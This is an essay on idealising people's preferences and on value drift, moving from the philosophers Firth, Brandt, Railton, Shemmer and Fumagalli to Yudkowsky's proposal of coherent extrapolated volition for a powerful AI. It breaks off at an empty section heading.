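# Would clearer thinking and calmer feeling improve human values? Idealised preferences and the problem of value drift

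## What it means to idealise a person's preferences

To idealise a person's preferences is to ask what they would want under better conditions, with more information, sounder reasoning, less bias or a calmer mind. Many philosophers have used the idea to define what is good for someone, and some have used it to define what is morally right. AI researchers took it up later because a powerful AI system that serves people needs some account of what they want, and what people ask for is a poor guide when they are ignorant, confused or angry. The idea seems like common sense in simple cases, and most of the dispute is about how far it applies beyond them.

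### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) began with a simple case. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A because he asked for it has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he chooses box A.

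There are several ways to state what went wrong, and Yudkowsky lists four:

- Fred would be disappointed by box A and happier with box B.
- He would look back on choosing A with regret, and on choosing B with satisfaction.
- What he wanted was "the box containing the diamond", and he picked A only because of a guess.
- If he had known where the diamond was, he would have picked B.

For Fred, all four statements favour the same box, so nobody has to ask which of them matters, but they can easily conflict. Suppose that box A is full of gravel, and that someone slips Fred a pill that makes him adore gravel and lose all interest in diamonds. He opens box A, is delighted, and never regrets it. The pill served him well if we judge by his happiness and lack of regret, but not if we judge by what he wanted when he walked in, because it replaced that want instead of satisfying it. Anyone who thinks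 that drugging Fred is not a way to help him is relying on the last two statements, which are easy to apply only because the want for the diamond stays fixed while the belief about the boxes changes.

### Correcting a means and changing an end

An intrinsic preference is a preference for something for its own sake. Fred wants box A only as a means to the diamond, so his preference for the box is not intrinsic. New information leads him to a better means without changing his end. Even someone who agrees with David Hume that reason can find means but cannot choose ends should accept this kind of correction.

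Defenders of idealisation usually support it with a series of examples, but few of these have this form. In one that does, a man takes his new puppy to the park to make it happy, but the puppy is in fact a simple robot with no experiences. Once he found out, he would stop caring about it in that way, but he would still have the same end, which was for a conscious animal to be happy.

Suppose a woman campaigns passionately for a cause and has every fact about it right. She hasn't noticed that her passion grew out of a wish to impress a friend, and if she noticed, she would give the cause up. She would learn where her preference came from, but this wouldn't show that campaigning fails to get her what she was after. Many admirable commitments started as attempts to impress someone, and another woman could make the same discovery about herself and carry on unbothered, without making any error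 an outsider could identify.

Circular preferences pose another problem. Someone might prefer a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she has a ticket to Los Angeles, she will pay a little to swap it for San Francisco, a little more for New York, and a little more again for Los Angeles, so she ends up with her original ticket and has paid three fees. If she thought about this, she would want to break the circle. She could do so by dropping any one of the three preferences, and each choice would leave a consistent ranking with a different city on top. Consistency gives her a reason to drop one but doesn't help her decide which, and learning more about the cities may not help either, because she may already know everything about them.

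Another case is a person who sadistically wishes for a colleague to fail but also wishes she did not feel this way. She isn't missing any information and hasn't made a mistake in reasoning, so "correcting" her means siding with one of her wishes against the other. Most people would side with the second, and they may well be right, but they need an argument for why a wish about her wishes should take priority.

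Yudkowsky also gives a case of this harder kind, in which Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. In fact Fred simply hates Steve, and his stated reason is a rationalisation. But he believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If we model Fred with less hatred, he is horrified at what he meant to do. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing. He also suspects that if people could routinely modify their own minds, they would see this regret as just like the regret over the wrong box.

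That comparison seems too quick. Fred still wants the diamond after he learns about the boxes, but he no longer wants Steve dead once his hatred is gone. Regret alone cannot settle which Fred to listen to, since weakening his scruples could just as easily produce a Fred who regrets letting Steve live. The case is persuasive because the present Fred already disapproves of hatred as a motive. If he were proud of his hatred and thought forgiveness was for the weak, nothing in him would support the change.

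### What each condition should remove

The philosopher Peter Railton argued in *Moral Realism* (1986) that the basic reason to idealise people's preferences is that what they want often reflects ignorance, confusion or lack of thought, as they discover in hindsight. Kawall (2013) describes the method as finding the flaws that commonly spoil ordinary people's reactions, then imagining a judge with traits that would eliminate those flaws.

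More information corrects false beliefs and fills in missing facts, as with the box. Faster or better thinking removes errors of inference and the limits of a short attention span. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would prefer a design with three ropes and a teddy bear. Correcting for bias removes favouritism towards oneself and the influence of whichever feature of a choice stands out. Reducing emotional distortion removes the influence of states such as rage, panic and craving, on the assumption that judgement would be sound without them.

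The first two are fairly uncontroversial, at least in small doses, though a person who knew everything might be hard to recognise as the same person. The other two have value judgements built into them. A mother who puts her own child ahead of strangers is biased by one standard and a good mother by another, and it is not clear what neutral fact could decide between the two descriptions.

Emotion complicates idealisation further, because some people need to be calmer and others need to feel more. A man whose hand is trapped under a boulder will die unless he cuts it off. He cannot bring himself to do it, but if he could consider the matter calmly, he would want himself to. Another man is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows the money would probably save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would give the money away. He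 needs more feeling, or at least a kind of understanding that brings feeling with it. Kawall includes empathy among the traits that theorists often give the ideal judge, while other theorists have asked for a judge without passions. A procedure meant to supply both calm and feeling needs a rule for which emotions to keep.

### Improvement and drift

Some changes in a person's values look like progress, such as losing a prejudice. Others look more like damage or accident, as when a guard hardens after ten years in a brutal prison, or an office worker slowly takes on the opinions of whoever sits at the next desk. Value drift is a change in someone's values that is not an improvement by the standard in use. The definition leaves the standard open because people disagree about what it should be.

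Moral realists think that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitude to them, so they can simply define improvement as values coming closer to the truth, and drift as any other change. On this view, there is a fact about whether a given change is improvement or drift, even though it may be very hard to tell which it is.

Many defenders of idealisation are not realists of this sort. They hold that things are good for a person *because* an idealised version of that person would want them. David Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) challenges this view by comparing attitudes to a watch. People have good reason to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, the reading would be correct even with a flat battery. Similarly, if a person's attitudes make things good for that person,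 defenders of idealisation need a reason why improved attitudes, rather than present ones, should determine what is good for that person. They can't answer that improved attitudes are more accurate, because on their view there is nothing independent for attitudes to be accurate about.

The obvious substitute is endorsement, a person's considered approval of one of their own values or of a change in it. A person can approve of a change before or after it happens. Approval afterwards is too easy to get, since Fred approves of the pill once he has taken it. Approval beforehand is safer, but it may rule out improvements that a person can only appreciate afterwards. For example, a man brought up to despise a neighbouring people might well refuse in advance the friendships that would end his contempt.

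### From Firth's observer to Yudkowsky's machine

In *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, Campbell (2018) credits Adam Smith, and before him his teacher Francis Hutcheson, with the idea that moral value depends on how an idealised spectator would react. The usual modern reference is Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), which analyses what moral statements mean. On Firth's account, to call an act wrong is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake and no passions, is consistent, and is otherwise an ordinary human being. Firth includes only non-moral facts because it would be circular to define "wrong" by the reactions of an observer who already knew what was wrong.

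Firth considered adding love and compassion to his list of the ideal observer's traits but decided against it. Although they may make someone a better person, he thought any help they give a judge comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, which his observer already had. Campbell's observer is benevolent by definition, and Campbell says it shares no trait with Firth's except perhaps a certain kind of rationality. When two theorists can build ideal observers with so little in common, much of the outcome must depend on the traits each one chose.

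Firth's observer judges for everyone, but later writers wanted to know what is good for one particular person, so they needed an improved version of that person. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's analysis can hardly achieve all its aims.

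Yudkowsky wanted a procedure for idealising preferences that an AI could carry out, starting from knowledge of an actual human mind, whereas a philosopher who defines a person's good by reference to a fully informed self never has to produce that self. He wanted this because he thought the alternatives were deadly. He warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also rejected writing a short list of moral principles into the machine, because anything people care about that the programmers forgot would then count for nothing.

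An AI that takes requests literally can do great harm, which is the argument for having it infer what people would want. Sometimes this inference is safe even when the person knows very little about the subject. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a member of a remote hunter-gatherer people, who has never heard of paperclips or solar systems but would still not want anyone to build an AI that turned solar systems into paperclips.

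Inferring what a person would want also has dangers, especially when the inference concerns their ultimate values. Fred can check a claim about the diamond by opening the box, but if an AI predicts that he would give up a value he now holds dear, he may be unable to check the prediction without first becoming the person it describes. Among humans, Yudkowsky favours a strict rule that a friend should not act on a guess about someone's deeper wishes beyond the point where that person would readily agree, because people guess badly and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. He does not simply apply this rule to a very powerful AI. In Yudkowsky's view, a genie that warns Fred about a fatal wish and then grants it because Fred insists has not helped him.

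A helper who correctly infers what a person wants must still decide what to do about it. The helper who knows about the diamond could treat Fred in very different ways: by telling him, opening both boxes, handing him box B, quietly moving the diamond into box A, or letting him learn from his mistake.

### Where the views part

Defenders of the fully informed self hold that the best standard of a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should extrapolate the wishes of humanity as a whole and act on them where they agree. Critics deny that any imagined self has authority over the actual one, and doubt that idealising a person picks out a single self. On a more cautious view, stepwise ratification, values may change only in small steps, and the person must approve each step just before it happens.

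These views differ on whether people who learn more and think longer revise their intrinsic preferences, or mostly find better ways to get what they already wanted. They also differ on whether such revisions converge, so that different starting points, or the same lessons in a different order, lead to the same values. Railton's reply to the worry that his ideal is too indefinite depends partly on the order of changes not mattering in the end, which he admitted was "a big 'if'". Other disagreements are over whether emotion distorts judgements of value or supplies part of what they need, and over what makes a change in values an improvement, given that the person who has changed will usually think it was one.

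## The case for trusting a fully informed self

On the simplest desire-based theory of well-being, something is good for a person whenever that person wants it. Few philosophers accept this, because people often want things that would harm them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the case of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. People also fail to want things they would love. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would enjoy the taste. Cases like these lead defenders of the fully informed self to reject people's actual desires as the standard for what is good for them.

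Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill. On Mill's test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for their well-being. Sobel also lists later defenders, including Brandt, Railton, Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Hare and John Harsanyi.

### Error without independent values

The view's main attraction is that it allows people to be wrong about their own good even if no values exist apart from anyone's attitudes. Sobel imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, although the two are incompatible and the marriage would make her miserable. She is mistaken because of what the marriage would be like and how she would respond to it. We can explain her mistake without having to say what a value of marriage independent of attitudes would be, or how anyone could detect it.

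Enoch's comparison with the watch challenges this, because it seems to leave improved attitudes with nothing to be accurate about. Sobel replies that they can be accurate about what an option would really be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure that toothpaste isn't spoiling the first taste. The tester can do this without knowing which flavour will win, or believing that one is best whatever anyone thinks of it. This is a good answer for ice cream, where the person lacks only a fair taste of each flavour, but it is less clear that it covers information that changes what the person likes.

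The view also ties a person's good to what could move that person. It would be odd to tell someone that a life of scholarship is good for him if it would never appeal to him, however well he understood it. Shemmer quotes the philosopher Connie Rosati's statement of this requirement, that learning what you would want for yourself under better conditions should move you somewhat, even if the thing itself still doesn't appeal to you. Rosati (1995) criticises these theories but grants that they seem to offer a standard for comparing very different lives, even if nobody could apply it when choosing between them.

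### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt wanted to criticise desires and aversions using only facts and logic. He concentrated on intrinsic ones, which by his test would persist even if the person stopped thinking about consequences.

Brandt called his method cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person may draw on the science of the day, factual claims that publicly available evidence supports, and the principles of logic. This is much less than omniscience, and Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt asks only for established facts, whereas Railton asks for full information. Information is relevant if thinking about it would affect particular desires, so a fact gloomy enough to dull every desire at once would presumably not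 count.

Brandt's method leaves out much of what happens in real therapy, including the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Sennett says in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excluded these because each could bring in someone's values. The method therefore excludes calm induced by someone else, though many people would consider calm an improvement in its own right.

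Suppose a large dog knocks over a four-year-old girl and stands over her barking. At thirty she still dreads all dogs, and her dread doesn't depend on believing they will hurt her. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Adrian Piper describes the kind of learning Brandt had in mind, in which a child comes to associate two things that occur together and the association spreads to anything similar. The remedy includes practice in telling apart the things the child lumped together.

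The woman would start with the facts that a single dog caused her fear, that it didn't bite her, and that her neighbour's spaniel has lived with small children for years without hurting anyone. She would then imagine these facts in detail, picturing the spaniel asleep under the children's table instead of reciting a statistic about bites. Doing this at her desk may do little, so she would do it when the spaniel trots up to her and the dread begins, and repeat it each day for as long as it takes.

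If the dread fades under this treatment, Brandt counts it as irrational. She might lose her fear but still dislike the smell of dogs and hate being licked. If no amount of thinking about dogs changed this, her dislike would count as rational. The verdicts depend only on what would happen if she went through the treatment, whether or not she actually does.

This lets Brandt distinguish between the two women who each discover that they took up a cause to impress a friend. If vivid awareness of this would end one woman's passion for the cause but not the other's, only the first woman's desire is irrational. Brandt does not need to find a mistake she made. He can also agree with Hume that no fact logically implies that an ultimate desire is wrong, because he relies only on the power of facts to weaken or create desires.

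Whether facts alone have this power is a question for psychology. Brandt's evidence was that many successful treatments include a stage in which patients confront facts about what they want. Sennett objects that Brandt separates this stage from the rest of the treatment. The objection has some force, because if a patient loses a phobia after a course of facts, relaxation and praise, we don't know that the facts would have been enough.

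### Stubborn desires and unpleasant facts

A desire might survive the treatment simply because it is too deeply ingrained for any fact to change it. Sennett gives the examples of a compulsive eater who knows exactly what he is doing to his health, and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after he has lost his family, job and friends. If vivid reflection would leave these cravings unchanged, they are rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt anticipated this, writing that some desires may resist every attempt to remove them because people learned them so firmly when young, and that "by my definition these qualify as rational."

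Piper attributes the problem to Brandt's account of relevance, which counts information as relevant only if it affects the desire. Piper imagines someone who wants to drink himself into oblivion and reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver. If the article doesn't affect his desire, Brandt's account makes it irrelevant to whether the desire is rational, however relevant it looks to everyone else. The man is therefore not ignoring relevant facts when he disregards it.

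Brandt replies that he uses "rational" in a weak sense. He means only that it is not irrational to have the desire, and someone who lacked it would not be irrational either. A defender could add that a rational craving doesn't make it rational to drink. The alcoholic presumably also wants his family back, and that desire would survive reflection too. With all the facts vividly in mind, he might put his family first even while the craving lasted.

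This helps with the alcoholic, but it means that a desire's surviving the treatment is only a weak reason to favour it. Sennett suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that the treatment neither weakens nor strengthens. That seems to describe the craving more naturally. But many ordinary desires, such as a love of music, would probably fall into this category too, and Brandt could then no longer replace "good" with "rationally desired", as he hoped to.

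The opposite problem is that a desire might fade merely because the facts are unpleasant to dwell on. A man who loves long dinners with his friends might start to picture, in full anatomical detail, what is happening in each person's stomach at every meal. These facts are well established, and they affect one particular desire. If he then loses his taste for dinner parties, it seems wrong to say that he has discovered something irrational about them.

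Piper quotes Brandt's reply to worries of this sort. Brandt said he had defined the treatment so as "to keep some touch with reality", and that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Imagining that the man would lose his appetite does not show that he would. Disgust often wears off with repetition; medical students, for example, go back to eating lunch after dissection classes. The man would also have to give equally vivid attention to whatever makes the dinners pleasant.

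Piper answers that "would actually diminish" is no more real than "could conceivably diminish", since both describe treatments that nobody has carried out. But the two differ, because we can conceive of a dropped wine glass bouncing while knowing that it would actually break. Piper's stronger objection is that Brandt can't know in advance which desires would survive. Brandt needs to know this to claim, as he does, that benevolent desires are rational.

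Brandt's reply does not deal with the diner whose disgust never wears off. Brandt must say that this man's love of dinner parties is irrational. Brandt could avoid this conclusion by ruling that digestion is not worth dwelling on at the table, but that would be a judgement about which facts deserve attention, and he designed the method to work without value judgements.

### From copying the informed self to taking its advice

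A richer idealisation runs into another difficulty. Suppose we give a lost tourist complete knowledge of the city and ask what she now wants. She doesn't want a map, because she already knows the way. But the actual tourist is lost and needs one, so her good can't consist in whatever her informed self wants for itself.

Differences in taste and training cause similar trouble. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and experienced the joy of proving complicated theorems. The informed self would like to spend the afternoon on a hard problem, but we can infer very little from that about how the labourer should spend his afternoon.

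Railton therefore defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. In a passage quoted in Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton calls the ordinary person A and the improved one A+. We ask A+ what he would want A to want, given that A will remain in his present position. So the informed tourist would want her actual self to want a map.

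Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If Lonnie knew the facts about his condition, he would want his actual self to want water or some other clear drink. This is true even though he has never considered the question, and would be true even if he insisted on the milk. The *Metapsychology* review emphasises that facts about a person's own dispositions make such claims true. Another traveller in a different condition might do better with milk.

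The example also shows how a person's good could influence what he wants even if he knows nothing about A+. If Lonnie happens to choose clear drinks on several trips and feels better each time, he may form a habit and eventually want such drinks for their own sake when he travels. His wants would then be closer to what his informed self would have recommended. Because Lonnie is invented, the example shows only how such learning could work. The learning also depends on prompt feedback from the body, which is harder to get when someone is choosing a religion or a career.

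### What the informed self could convey

Taking advice from the informed self only helps if we know how it decides what to advise. Shemmer points out that wanting something for another person doesn't make it good for them. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but the cleaning would be good for John. If an informed self wanted leisure for itself and hard labour for the actual person, we would suspect it of cruelty before concluding that the labour was good for that person.

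Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards people means aiming at their good, which the theory was supposed to explain. Shemmer argues that, for the same reason, we can't tell the informed self to recommend whatever the actual person would find most pleasant. Part of the appeal of basing well-being on desire was that it would give a clear meaning to vague ideas such as pleasure.

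Shemmer instead requires that the advice be reasonable and respect the person's autonomy. The informed self should not want the person to adopt a desire that they could not, even in principle, reasonably accept. The person need not understand the reasons, but someone they have good grounds to trust must be able to. The procedure must also give a definite answer, because on Railton's view there is no other way to say what is good for someone.

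These requirements rule out the most obvious readings of Railton's definition. Suppose you are about to drink what you think is gin, but the glass contains bitter lemonade, which you dislike. Your informed self might want you to stop wanting the drink. Since you still believe it is gin, your desire would then vanish for no reason you could see, and Shemmer thinks it would be crazy to wish this on anyone just to spare them some lemonade. Or your informed self might ask what you should want if you had all of its information. But then you would have become the informed self, and we would be back to copying it.

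Shemmer concludes that the informed self may want you to have a desire only if it would be rational for you to adopt that desire on learning of the recommendation. This limits its advice to what it could justify to you or to someone you trust. If your glass contains petrol, advice not to drink it easily meets this condition, since someone could show you evidence that it is petrol, and you already want to stay alive.

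Suppose you have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and your informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that this self cannot justify recommending vanilla to you. Tasting vanilla gave it a new preference, but that doesn't show that vanilla serves any goal you already have. The informed self might claim that mango gives exactly the kind of delight you already seek, but nobody could check that the two experiences are alike. Its preferences may also keep changing, since even a fully informed person learns something from living another day, and advice that changed with them would not give a definite account of your good. Shemmer argues that advice stays fixed if it rests on your own goals, or goals you have reason to adopt, together with publicly available information about how to achieve them.

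The theory then gives the wrong answer in cases that seem easy. A man in the mood for an action film goes to the latest Bond film. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him wish for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. He would have loved the drama next door, and most of us would say it would have been better for him. But Shemmer thinks no information available beforehand could have justified changing his desire, so his informed self could not reasonably have wanted him to want the drama.

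A more serious case concerns a man whose hatred of gay people reflects his deepest feelings. His informed self has spent two weeks on an island with a gay man and now respects gay people. The change looks like a great improvement to us and to the informed self, but to the actual man it seems that isolation has driven his counterpart mad. Shemmer thinks the man has no good grounds for believing otherwise. We can either give up the theory or accept that a person's good depends only on present desires and on those the person has good reason to acquire.

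The argument is less convincing about films than about hatred. People often take advice about taste without being able to inspect the adviser's experience. If a friend has been right about twenty films in a row, it is reasonable to trust her about the next one, and an informed self could build a similar record. Railton could also point to the words "or to pursue" in his definition. The informed self might want the man to go to the drama without wanting his desires to change suddenly, although the man would still need some reason to go. A record of good film recommendations would not help much with the man who hates gay people, because he would reject the standard used to judge whether advice on that subject had turned out well. The informed self's advice is therefore easier to defend when it serves ends the person already has than when it requires new ones.

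### Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences

*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) is the most recent defence of these theories, and a more modest one. Fumagalli distinguishes actual, informed and ideal preferences. Informed preferences are those people can form from accurate information and careful judgement about their options. Ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. Fumagalli defends theories based on informed preferences and calls the ideal version untenable, citing Sobel, Rosati and Loeb among others who doubt that a fully informed self could speak for the actual person. He keeps Railton's focus on what the improved person would prefer for the actual one, which even Sobel, in an earlier paper, called "a step in the right direction".

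Fumagalli answers five objections to the theory. One, raised by some economists, is that it imagines a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person, though psychology offers no evidence of one. He replies that the theory sets conditions on preferences and needs no such agent. He cites the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as better for someone if that person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choice changes with an irrelevant feature of the situation, they leave the question open unless they can show that the person misunderstood the options.

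Other critics say that nobody can work out what people's informed preferences are, because there are usually several ways to make inconsistent preferences consistent. Fumagalli thinks they exaggerate the problem. If someone will pay between four and seven pounds for a ticket, depending on how the seller describes it, an economist can still give a range for its value to that person. Eye-tracking can show whether people noticed an option, and factual questions can show whether they understood it. He also cites experiments in which people were willing to revise their choices once they saw that they were circular. These experiments support the demand for consistency, but they don't help the traveller with the three cities, who already wants to revise her circular preferences.

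The deepest objection Fumagalli considers is that preferring something doesn't make it good for you, even if the preference is well informed. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson hold that preferences are at most evidence of what is good for people, and good evidence only when people seek their own benefit and judge it well. Fumagalli replies that we need some theory of welfare to tell when preferences are good evidence, and that rival theories also face disputed cases. He adds that satisfying well-informed, consistent preferences tends to leave people better off. But Hausman and McPherson could accept this, since we would expect it if informed people were better at recognising what is good for them. Fumagalli shows that their alternative has problems too, but he doesn't show that informed preferences make things good.

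His last two replies concern the idea of a preference. Some economists use the word for a pattern of choices and others for a state of mind, and he thinks each use can suit a different purpose. Some critics would replace preferences with more basic desires or with brain measurements. He answers that philosophers disagree just as much about which desires matter, and that the same brain process can underlie both good and bad choices.

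Fumagalli drops the requirement of full information, so he doesn't have to imagine a person who has experienced every possible life. He then has to say how much information is enough, and he answers that it may vary with the person and the choice. This is reasonable for an economist studying pensions, because most people agree on what a saver needs to know. It is harder to apply to someone deciding whether to keep a religious faith, because believers and unbelievers disagree about which facts and experiences an informed choice would require.

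## Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate human wishes

Fumagalli gave up on full information because he doubted that a fully informed self could speak for the actual person. Yudkowsky kept an even more demanding ideal. He proposed that an extremely powerful AI should start by predicting what people would wish for if they met that ideal, and act on those wishes where they agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and warned in 2004 that he was describing what he wanted such an AI to do, not how to build it.

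The AI would need a procedure that takes knowledge about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, and produces a verdict on what Fred would want. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "dynamic". Fred would presumably object to a dynamic that replaced him with a potted plant in the model and read his wishes off the movement of its leaves. Whether a dynamic is a good one therefore depends largely on which changes the AI makes to its model of Fred. Yudkowsky lists the changes he proposes in a single sentence, which he admits is poetic.

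### What each clause adds

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together".

Knowing more leads Fred to the right box, but it doesn't always settle what he wants. Yudkowsky imagines a case where the helper knows where the diamond is but still can't satisfy Fred. Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but he would still be indignant to find box A empty.

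Yudkowsky's phrase "thought faster" also covers thinking smarter, through any straightforward upgrade of a person's existing mental processes, such as more neurons or more computing power. After an extra week of thought Fred is still recognisably Fred, but with ten times as many neurons he might reach conclusions that today's Fred could not follow. Yudkowsky treats this as a drawback that grows as the extrapolated wish becomes harder for the present person to understand.

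Yudkowsky's proposal asks what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. This goes beyond Railton's ideal, which gives a person full information and perfect reasoning but doesn't aim to improve their character. Yudkowsky thinks everyone has parts they would change if they could, and he uses "humane" for what humans wish they were, as opposed to what they are. Imagining these changes can make a person easier to predict. Someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. It can also make prediction harder, because someone who is unsure what sort of person to become is unsure about everything that depends on it.

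Yudkowsky includes the clause about growing up together because people change their minds through contact with others. If the AI modelled each person deciding alone, it would predict people who would never exist. Yudkowsky also hopes that social contact makes people kinder. But a prison guard who hardens over ten years has also changed in the company of others, so the AI needs some way to tell good company from bad. Yudkowsky suggests that the extrapolated wishes could themselves rule out some influences, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

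In the rest of the sentence, Yudkowsky describes how the AI should use the results. If humanity's future depends on a decision people haven't made yet, the AI should keep the options open and wait. If people's wishes conflict, it should not simply side with the majority, because a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%.

The extrapolation must also proceed "as we wish that extrapolated". Before asking what Fred's improved self wants, the AI asks which of his desires Fred wants it to take into account. This looks circular, since Fred's wishes about his wishes might need improving too, and critics argue that the regress never ends. Yudkowsky proposes working in rounds, starting from the actual person. The AI first asks what definition of wisdom Fred would choose if he knew more and thought faster, since making him wiser would already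 require a definition. It then applies that definition and asks the slightly wiser Fred for a better one. Yudkowsky hopes that these rounds will reach a steady state. The method gives the AI a starting point, but it doesn't guarantee that the definitions will stop changing, or that they would end in the same place if the first round had gone differently.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far an AI can trust an extrapolated wish, and explains two of them with bananas.

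Spread is unpredictability. It may be predictable whether you will want a banana tomorrow, or you might have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on events that are random, unknown or too complicated to compute. Muddle is self-contradiction. If you got a banana tomorrow you wouldn't want it, but if you didn't get one you would complain that you had wanted it. Better prediction could reduce some kinds of spread but not muddle, since even a perfect forecaster could not please you, whether or not you got the banana.

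Distance measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to you as you are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, you would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

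Fred the hunter-gatherer would have to study for years before he could write the code for a safe AI, and today's Fred might not recognise the man he became (distance). Slightly different histories would also lead him to write different code (spread).

Yudkowsky calls these measures ad hoc and expects to replace them. He gives no units for them, so an AI designer couldn't use his account to decide whether to trust a wish with little spread and great distance more than one with great spread and little distance.

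### Fred's hatred of Steve

Yudkowsky uses the case of Fred, who plans to kill Steve out of a hatred he disapproves of, to show how the clauses are supposed to work together. Fred hopes to hate nobody one day, partly because he believes a myth from his home islands that he can grow into a celestial being of pure energy. The AI corrects this belief in its model of Fred and lets the modelled Fred grow older. In the story, his wish to be free of hatred survives the correction and deepens over the years.

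The AI then works back through Fred's past and finds that his decision to kill came from hatred. It reduces the hatred in the model and predicts that Fred would disown the plan. Yudkowsky counts this as a medium-distance conclusion, because the actual Fred would need a lot of persuading.

The AI reduces Fred's hatred because he wants to be rid of it and would still want this if he knew more. If that wish had disappeared along with the myth, the AI could still point to Fred's belief that hatred is no reason to kill, but it would have much less reason to model him without hatred.

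Yudkowsky doesn't say how far to reduce Fred's hatred. Fred might still want Steve dead if he hated slightly less, but if he felt no hatred, he might stop caring about wrongs that Steve has really done. Fred hopes to hate nobody, which suggests removing all of it, but most people's wishes about their own characters are vaguer. Someone who wishes she were "less angry" has not said how angry she wants to be, and the answer could change what the AI concludes about everything she is angry about.

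### A strong veto and a weak command

After extrapolating everyone's wishes, the AI has to decide which ones justify action. In Yudkowsky's first version, the case for acting on a wish grows as more people share it and shrinks as more people actively oppose it. It also grows when people back the wish with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". He wants it to be easier to counter a wish than to build support for it.

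Preventing something therefore takes less agreement than bringing it about, and the difference grows the more distant our future selves are from us. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this probably justifies stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but he doesn't think it justifies encouraging people today to fill their lives with cheesecake.

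If the prediction is wrong, the ban does very little harm, since hardly anyone wants to destroy cheesecakes, while the command would have deprived people of the lives they would otherwise have led. But some bans, such as one on having children, would shape the future as thoroughly as any command. Yudkowsky's rule partly allows for this, because it requires less agreement only when the ban rules out a narrow range of possible futures.

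The proposal takes emotion into account, since strongly felt wishes count for more. Fred's predicted horror at killing Steve, for example, counts against the killing. Yudkowsky considers a design that would extrapolate compassion but not hatred, and rejects it because the designer's belief that compassion is good and hatred bad is itself a human judgement. He wants the AI to extrapolate the capacity for such judgements instead of having a programmer sort the emotions beforehand.

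Yudkowsky argues that giving weight to strong feeling need not favour fanatics, because hatreds tend to cancel out. When two peoples hate each other, each side's wish to harm the other is offset by an equally strong opposing wish. The wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. This argument is reasonable for feuds between evenly matched groups, but it doesn't help a small minority whom nearly everyone else despises. Some of that contempt might disappear if people knew more, but that would be due to the proposal's other clauses.

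Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky moves the rules on coherence and influence out of the starting procedure and makes them optional extras that humanity's extrapolated wishes might adopt afterwards. He had realised that he was confusing a procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a description of a world he would enjoy living in. If the starting procedure demanded broad agreement before any large change, people would also need broad agreement to change the procedure. A requirement to compromise would be especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it. The rules could stay in the starting procedure only if they didn't make it too hard to revise.

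This solves the problem of inertia but weakens the protection the cheesecake rule offered. A strong enough victory in the first round could rewrite the whole system, including any limits on what distant selves may command. Yudkowsky said he could imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but would want a comprehensible reason for doing so.

### A starting procedure that people would rewrite

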